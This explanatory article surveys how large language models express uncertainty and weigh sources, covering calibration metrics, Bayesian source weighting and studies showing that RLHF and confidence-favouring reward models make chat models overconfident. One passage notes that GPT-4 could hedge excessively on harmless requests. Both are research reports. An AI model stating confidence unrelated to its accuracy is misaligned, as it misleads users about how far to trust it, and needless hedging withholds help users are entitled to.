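# How well large language models handle uncertainty and source quality, and how this has changed across model generations

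## What it means to handle uncertainty and sources well

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Millions of people now ask questions of chat assistants built on these models, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A model handles uncertainty well if it expresses more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong. It handles sources well if reliable documents influence its answers more than unreliable ones do. Researchers have borrowed their measures for uncertainty from weather forecasting and psychology, and probability theory provides the natural standard for the use of sources.

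Suppose a traveller asks a chat assistant whether a small-town museum opens on Mondays. The model's training text included an old visitor guide, so its memory suggests the museum is closed. The assistant also searches the web, and the top result, an undated travel listing, shows the museum as open every day. A good reply depends on estimating how often the model is right when it answers such questions from memory, given that opening hours change, and how often undated travel listings are right about opening hours. If the two estimates are close, the assistant could sensibly tell the traveller that the evidence conflicts and suggest a phone call, but doing this for every question would be useless.

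### How developers make a chat model

Language models are first trained to predict tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are mostly random. Training on more text adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, until it assigns most of the probability to continuations that fit, such as "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the program picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

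This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, since the web has many lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI describes it as the step that makes a model "safer and more usable". The most relevant method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it named RLHF as part of the model's training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and scores new answers. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. The score reflects what people prefer, which only partly matches what is true.

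A reasoning model gets further post-training that teaches it to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training data. A new model may therefore differ from the last one mainly in its post-training, and how often it expresses doubt can change even if the facts it has learned have not.

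### Where to look for a model's uncertainty

The most direct place is the token probability, the probability that the model computes internally for the next piece of text. For a whole answer, the probabilities multiply:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which here gives about 0.71. Companies often withhold access to these probabilities for their commercial models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for using other signals.

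There is also a conceptual problem with token probabilities. They describe wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, and a model that splits its probability among them looks unsure when it is not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by looking at a different signal, the disagreement between repeated answers. They put the same question to the model several times and sorted the replies into groups by meaning: two replies belong together if each implies the other. Then they computed the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread,

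$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of probability that falls on meaning $c$. If all ten replies mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gives one variant of a protein and sometimes another, with nothing in the question changed. Repetition exposes that kind of arbitrary error. It cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception from its training text, as Farquhar and colleagues themselves point out. Repeated answers also cost several times as much to produce as one.

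Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes in its answer, as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Users see this, but not the model's underlying probabilities or repeated samples. Researchers can get numbers by asking for them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to one. Confidence expressed in words is harder to measure. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a second model to judge how much doubt the hedging in each answer conveyed, so the result depends partly on the judge.

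These signals can disagree. A model may compute sensible token probabilities and still write "I'm certain" after every answer, or the reverse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) therefore ask evaluators to state which signal they are testing. Only the model's written confidence matters to the traveller at the museum door.

### Calibration, and how to score it

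Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, just as one wet day doesn't show that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong.

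The simplest summary is average confidence minus accuracy. A model is overconfident if the difference is positive and underconfident if it is negative. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is 20 points too confident on half its answers and 20 points too unsure on the other half has a difference of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

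$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The half-and-half model above would have an ECE of 0.20. ECE depends somewhat on where researchers draw the bins. They often use ten equal bins, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh to catch claims of complete certainty, meaning answers at exactly 100%.

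The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability given, $p_i$, and the outcome, $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the sum and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is 2.50, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the model had stated 70% confidence each time, each right answer would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a score of 0.21.

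No other constant figure would have done better than 70%. For a model that is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always writes the same confidence $p$, the score works out as

$$\mathrm{BS} = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term, here $0.2^2 = 0.04$, is the penalty for miscalibration, and honest reporting removes it. The second, here 0.21, is the penalty for not knowing which answers are wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and researchers later built training rewards on it for this reason.

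Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* as a way to grade weather forecasters without tempting them to forecast something other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". In his example, it rains on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who cannot tell which occasions will be rainy does best to forecast 30% every time. This earns 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately and so gives scores twice as high as the modern scale. The modern score is 0.21, the same as for the model above and for the same reason.

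### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The model that writes 70% after all ten answers is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is no help at all in deciding which seven to believe. That takes a separate ability, to put higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, use the psychologists' terms for the pair: absolute accuracy for calibration and relative accuracy for ranking. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a right answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Four ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers, seven of them right, show how far the measures can diverge (ties count as half in the last column):

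| Confidence the model writes | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 99% on the seven right; 95% on the three wrong | 28 points | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but the numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value. Someone who knew how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy could correct the numbers with a conversion table. That wouldn't work for the model in the second row, because its confidence doesn't contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

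Ranking also makes abstaining worthwhile. A model abstains when it writes "I don't know" or declines to answer instead of guessing. If the model in the third row abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50%, it would answer five questions and get all five right, but it would also withhold two right answers. The model in the second row would answer either every question or none, whatever the threshold. Abstaining also needs its own measure, since a model can keep its error count low by refusing most questions. For instance, the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it failed to get right.

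Good calibration and good ranking do not show that a model knows the answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues include questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, with four options to choose from. A model that picks at random and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it knows nothing about the answer. Its expected Brier score is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, which is lower, and so nominally better, than the 0.21 of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence. This happens because the score measures how well a model forecasts whether its answer is right, which is fairly easy when the answer is probably wrong. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy beside it, and scores from tests of different difficulty do not belong in one ranking.

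The opposite case is a model that gets 95 questions out of 100 right and states 60% confidence in each answer. Despite its high accuracy, its ECE is 0.35, and its user will waste a lot of time checking correct answers.

### A standard for sources

Everything so far concerns a model's judgement of its own answer. When a model judges someone else's claim, it should give each source influence in proportion to its reliability and its independence from the other sources. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate that influence.

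In the museum example, leaving aside the model's memory, the museum's own website lists it as closed on Mondays, while a travel listing shows it as open. We assume that such websites are right about this 90% of the time and such listings 60% of the time. We also assume that their errors are independent, that each source is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and that the odds were even before reading either. If the museum is closed, the chance of this disagreement is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. If it is open, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 that the museum is closed, a probability of about 86%.

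The figure would have been 90% with the website alone, so the listing lowers it by about four points, and it should lower it no further. A reply that treats the question as open because there is one source on each side discards most of the evidence. Ignoring the listing altogether is a much smaller mistake.

Now suppose the search turns up five more travel pages that list the museum as open, all copied from the first listing. If they were copied without checking, they would carry the same text whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 6 to 1. A reader who took all six listings as independent would divide the original odds of 9 to 1 by 1.5 for each one, get $9 / 1.5^6$, or about 0.8 to 1, and conclude that the museum is probably open. That conclusion would be correct if the six were independent. The number of pages that agree is therefore good evidence only when the pages are independent,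 and to judge whether they are, a reader has to look for shared wording, a shared error or a common origin.

A model can count its own memory as one more source in the same calculation, so weighing sources well also depends on knowing how reliable its memory is. Suppose its answers from memory are right 80% of the time on questions like this one, and the only page it finds is right 90% of the time and contradicts it. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of the page, or about 69%. If the model put 99% on its memory instead, it would override the page, and at 50% it would repeat whatever it reads. The calculation also assumes that the memory and the page are independent, which they may not be, because the page, or the page it copied, may have been part of the training text.

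In a real search, a model doesn't know each web page's error rate, so it has to estimate reliability from signs such as who published the page, when, and on what evidence. Most questions also have more than two possible answers. The exact figure of 86% therefore matters less than which features of a source should give it more influence. A source should have more influence if it has a better record, but not because other pages copy it or because it sounds more confident without evidence to support that confidence.

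### Why generations are hard to compare

To find out whether newer models do better, researchers would ideally give every model since 2020 the same test. One obstacle is that newer models make too few errors on older tests. If a model gets 97% of 200 questions right, only six wrong answers remain to show how it behaves when it is wrong. If it states 99% confidence in every answer, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is only two points, which looks excellent. But this doesn't show whether it would also state 99% on questions it gets wrong half the time. Tao and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test from June 2024, partly because older tests had become too easy in this way. Harder questions produce more errors, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier models' results on the older tests.

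Calibration results depend on the wording of the test. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average length-adjusted probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Two studies from different years that use different prompts can therefore disagree about calibration even if the models do not differ. Results also depend on how refusals are scored. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess at 25%,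 because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better.

A figure for "ChatGPT" or "GPT-5" means little without a version, a date and a setting. Cash and colleagues tested the best version of each chatbot that was free to the public at the time, and Google's Bard became Gemini during the project. One name can also cover several systems at once. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three settings that share a base model but differ in how much the model reasons before it answers.

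Developers could settle much of this by publishing calibration figures for each release, but they mostly do not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of tests but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's older technical report on GPT-4.

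## 2020 to 2022: language models before chat training

Calibration was easier to study before ChatGPT. The best-known model of the period was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers could read the token probabilities behind its answers and had a theoretical reason to expect those probabilities to be roughly calibrated.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

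During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after a certain phrase, people write "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. At 0.9 the average loss rises to 0.76, and at 0.99 to 1.39, because the loss is so large each time the next word is "right". The average loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency, so log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

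This only shows that a perfect predictor would be calibrated, and no real model predicts text perfectly. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that even an imperfect model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions would reduce the loss by much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simpler version of the argument. If a model assigns too much total probability to the texts whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss. Training consists of small changes that reduce the loss, so if the model is flexible enough to allow this change, training should already have made it.

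The argument applies to base models, on text that resembles their training text. Calibration also doesn't make them truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated base model has to produce some falsehoods about arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from patterns in the data, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may spread its probability sensibly over many dates, but the program then picks one, and the reader sees only that date, not the probabilities.

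### From words to claims

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated claims, because a model divides the probability of a fact among its different wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people rarely write "U.S. of A.". In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

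Much of the miscalibration may come from how the probabilities are read. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated by this measure on trivia and maths questions when they answered straight away. These models were newer than Jiang's, so this doesn't overturn the earlier finding. The proposed explanation extends the argument about the loss. If a model puts 70% on one meaning and is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by shifting probability away from every wording of that meaning. To do so, it has to predict how likely it is to give that answer before it produces the first word. This is easy for the capital of France and hard for a maths problem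 with many steps, and the base models were indeed poorly calibrated on maths when they wrote out their working. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only parts of this mechanism and call it a conjecture.

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help when a model imitates false claims, because the log loss trains the model to predict what people write. If most pages about broken mirrors mention bad luck, a model that gives "bad luck" a high probability predicts the text well, even though breaking a mirror doesn't cause bad luck.

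### Larger models repeated more popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" was truthful. With the same prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) answered 37% of the questions truthfully, while the largest answered only 20% truthfully. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied only "You smash a mirror", and the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully.

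The headline comparison makes the small models look better than they were, because their answers were often irrelevant or empty. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14% for the smallest model and 18% for the largest, so the larger model mostly replaced harmless non-answers with specific falsehoods. The test was also biased against the largest GPT-3 model, since Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by trying them on that model and discarding those it consistently got right. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that they had not used for filtering. And when they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Imitation of common errors explains this pattern better than difficulty with the style of the questions does.

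The best model score, 58%, came from the largest GPT-3 model with a few lines of prompt text that encouraged truthful answers. The prompt made the model abstain much more often, which accounted for almost all of the gain. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, some with post-training and one with more carefully filtered training text. The earlier finding that bigger models are less truthful did not hold for the largest of these, whose truthfulness rose with size. All the newer models still scored well below the human participant.

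### Asking a model to grade itself

Results on the same questions were much better when the model could see the possible answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers listed the options under letters, such as "(A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson" for the first US president, and measured the probability that the model gave to each letter. Because a single token stood for each option, the probability was no longer split between different wordings of the same answer. In this format, larger models did not do worse on TruthfulQA, and the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA, exam questions and a large collection of other tasks.

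Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also when the prompt included solved examples. But Nakkiran and colleagues found no clear effect of size in base models. The two studies measured different signals, and small models may have had trouble with the lettered format.

The format had a weakness. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Comparing a few concrete options is easier than judging whether any of them is right, and a user who asks an open question needs the second kind of judgement. The researchers therefore tried a procedure that they called P(True):

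1. Put a question to the model and let it write an answer.
2. Show the model the question again with that answer, and ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
3. Read the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

Without examples, this worked badly, and P(True) mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples to the prompt improved the results. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by smaller models. This makes sense if a model's mistakes are answers that it rates as plausible.

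### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires an answer to grade. They let a model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added an output to the model that produced a single probability, and trained the whole model to predict these labels. At test time, they read this probability before the model had written anything.

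P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows the largest model's results on other tasks. The columns on the right are for a version also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training only | Brier score, trivia training only | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, wider training |
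|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions by how likely it was to get them right even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its probabilities were inaccurate and its Brier score was worse. On story completion it gave consistently low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%. On unfamiliar tasks, the models trained only on trivia were mostly underconfident.

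P(IK) could also have measured how hard a question is in general, rather than what a particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the second. On questions that only the second got right, its average was 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the first. So P(IK) contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

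One experiment tested how sources affect P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles. For maths problems, irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but less than good hints did. It is easier to estimate whether a text contains an answer than whether that answer is correct.

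### A first look at RLHF

Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick experiment on models that had gone through RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, as one would expect from training that concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward. A single change of temperature largely repaired this on three different tests. Temperature is a setting, $T$, that flattens a model's probabilities when it is above 1:

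$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 2.5$, which turns a split of 97% to 3% between two options into about 80% to 20%. This lowers the model's confidence without changing which option it favours. If such a uniform correction works, RLHF must have kept most of the information about likely errors and made the probabilities too extreme. They warned that heavier training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix, and OpenAI reported a loss of calibration in GPT-4 the following year.

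### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

All these methods use probabilities that users never see. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wanted the model to state its confidence in its output. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 and people find different problems hard. A model that copied human expressions of doubt would sound sure about 2 × 3 × 7, which GPT-3 often got wrong.

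The researchers sorted addition and subtraction problems into narrow types, for instance by the number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They used that percentage as the confidence label for every answer of that type. They then trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a line such as "Confidence: 61%". The labels were crude, since even an easy problem such as "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low figure under this scheme if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

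The researchers then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic problems, leaving its answers unchanged and scoring only its stated confidence. On questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). A constant figure taken from the training problems scored 0.34, and GPT-3's token probabilities scored 0.37, partly because they were split among the many correct answers. The stated confidence was still too low, since GPT-3 was right far more often on these questions than on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant figure (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

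Lin and colleagues also asked whether the training had created this ability or uncovered it. Giving GPT-3 50 examples in the prompt, without training, worked almost as well as training it on the full set, and 50 examples are too few to teach a model which of many kinds of problem it finds hard. They took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something like its own uncertainty. In another version of the experiment, GPT-3 expressed its confidence with one of five labels, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest". The ordinary meaning of the words contributed nothing measurable, so the model was learning to attach labels to a signal it already had.

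By the end of 2022, researchers had good evidence that base models contained usable information about when they were likely to be wrong. To extract it, they had to give the model lettered answer options, train an extra output or supply dozens of worked examples. Someone who just typed a question into GPT-3 could judge its certainty only from the wording of the answer, and GPT-3 stated as fact that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

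## From 2022: chat training and the rise of overconfidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the calibration of GPT-4 before and after post-training, using the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each plot groups the probabilities the model gave to options A to D into bins and shows how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

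On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, the base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained version was much better. OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the post-training data, however. So post-training made GPT-4 less likely to repeat common sayings as fact but also made its probabilities less accurate.

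A newer model can still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When the models gave an answer a probability of about 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of GPT-4's greater ability from that of any difference in post-training.

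### Repeating the comparison on open models

Several companies publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so outside researchers can repeat OpenAI's comparison. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six models on MMLU, using token probabilities. They tested the post-trained versions twice, once with the question as plain text and once inside the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

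| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
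| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made calibration worse in every model. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat template added only another 0.03. The increase from post-training ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model.

"Post-training" here covers everything that a developer did after the base model, so this comparison can't show which step made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, each with one more training step than the last. The second version added supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers using the same log loss as the base model's training. The third added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.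 This result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the problem comes from learning preferences.

### How a mild preference becomes near-certainty

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain the difference by what each kind of training rewards. Log loss penalises a model for giving an answer more probability than its frequency in the training text justifies. Training on preferences has no such penalty. In RLHF, the model that scores answers is called the reward model. Its score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, written $R(x,y)$, predicts which of two answers a rater will choose:

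$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

When the developer trains the chat model on these scores, the standard recipe includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The probabilities that best balance score and penalty are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and raters prefer the first one 60% of the time. The difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the first answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, raising its probability from 50% to 98%. That probability is no longer an estimate of how often the answer is right, and it is also well above the 60% rate at which raters preferred it.

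Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but Xie and colleagues describe the same tendency in PPO and GRPO, the two most common algorithms. Each update raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected, so even a slight advantage, repeated over many updates, can push a probability close to 1. DPO uses no separate reward model, and its loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, regardless of their absolute probabilities.

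All of this concerns token probabilities. Chat training could also change the wording of answers, if raters or reward models score confident-sounding answers higher.

### Raters disliked hedging more than they liked certainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain text did somewhat better than text with expressions of certainty, and text with expressions of doubt did worst. So raters penalised hedging, but they didn't reward expressions of certainty over plain statements.

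These differences are small and may partly reflect the quality of the answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested chat models, hedged answers were right less often than confident ones, so a rater may reject a hedged answer because it is wrong rather than because it is hedged.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with responses that broke off before the answer, such as "I think it's", so the quality of the answer couldn't affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Under the preference formula above, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. One shouldn't take that figure literally, because broken-off responses are unlike the reward model's training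 texts. But the scores suggest that a reward model can turn a slight bias in the data into a heavy penalty.

Zhou and colleagues also compared successive stages of GPT-3. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the version with RLHF did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. But RLHF does not always reduce hedging. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could become too cautious after RLHF and hedge excessively on harmless requests.

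### Testing the reward model directly

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models consistently scored an answer higher when it stated high confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so differences in quality could not explain the result. When the researchers gave the bad answer in a pair high confidence and the good answer low confidence, the reward models picked the bad answer much more often than they had without the added scores.

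They then trained a chat model, based on Llama 3 (8B), with an ordinary reward model of this kind. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score along with the answer. After training, the model got 10% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered without writing out its working, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5. On an object-counting test, it was right 50% of the time, with an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of 0.5. Both results are consistent with a model that gives the maximum confidence score after every answer.

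But the model was already badly overconfident before RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it got 12% of the same maths problems right and had an ECE of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. Ordinary RLHF, without the prompts about confidence, often seemed to help, lowering the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons on the Llama model. Leng and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as a decline in calibration.

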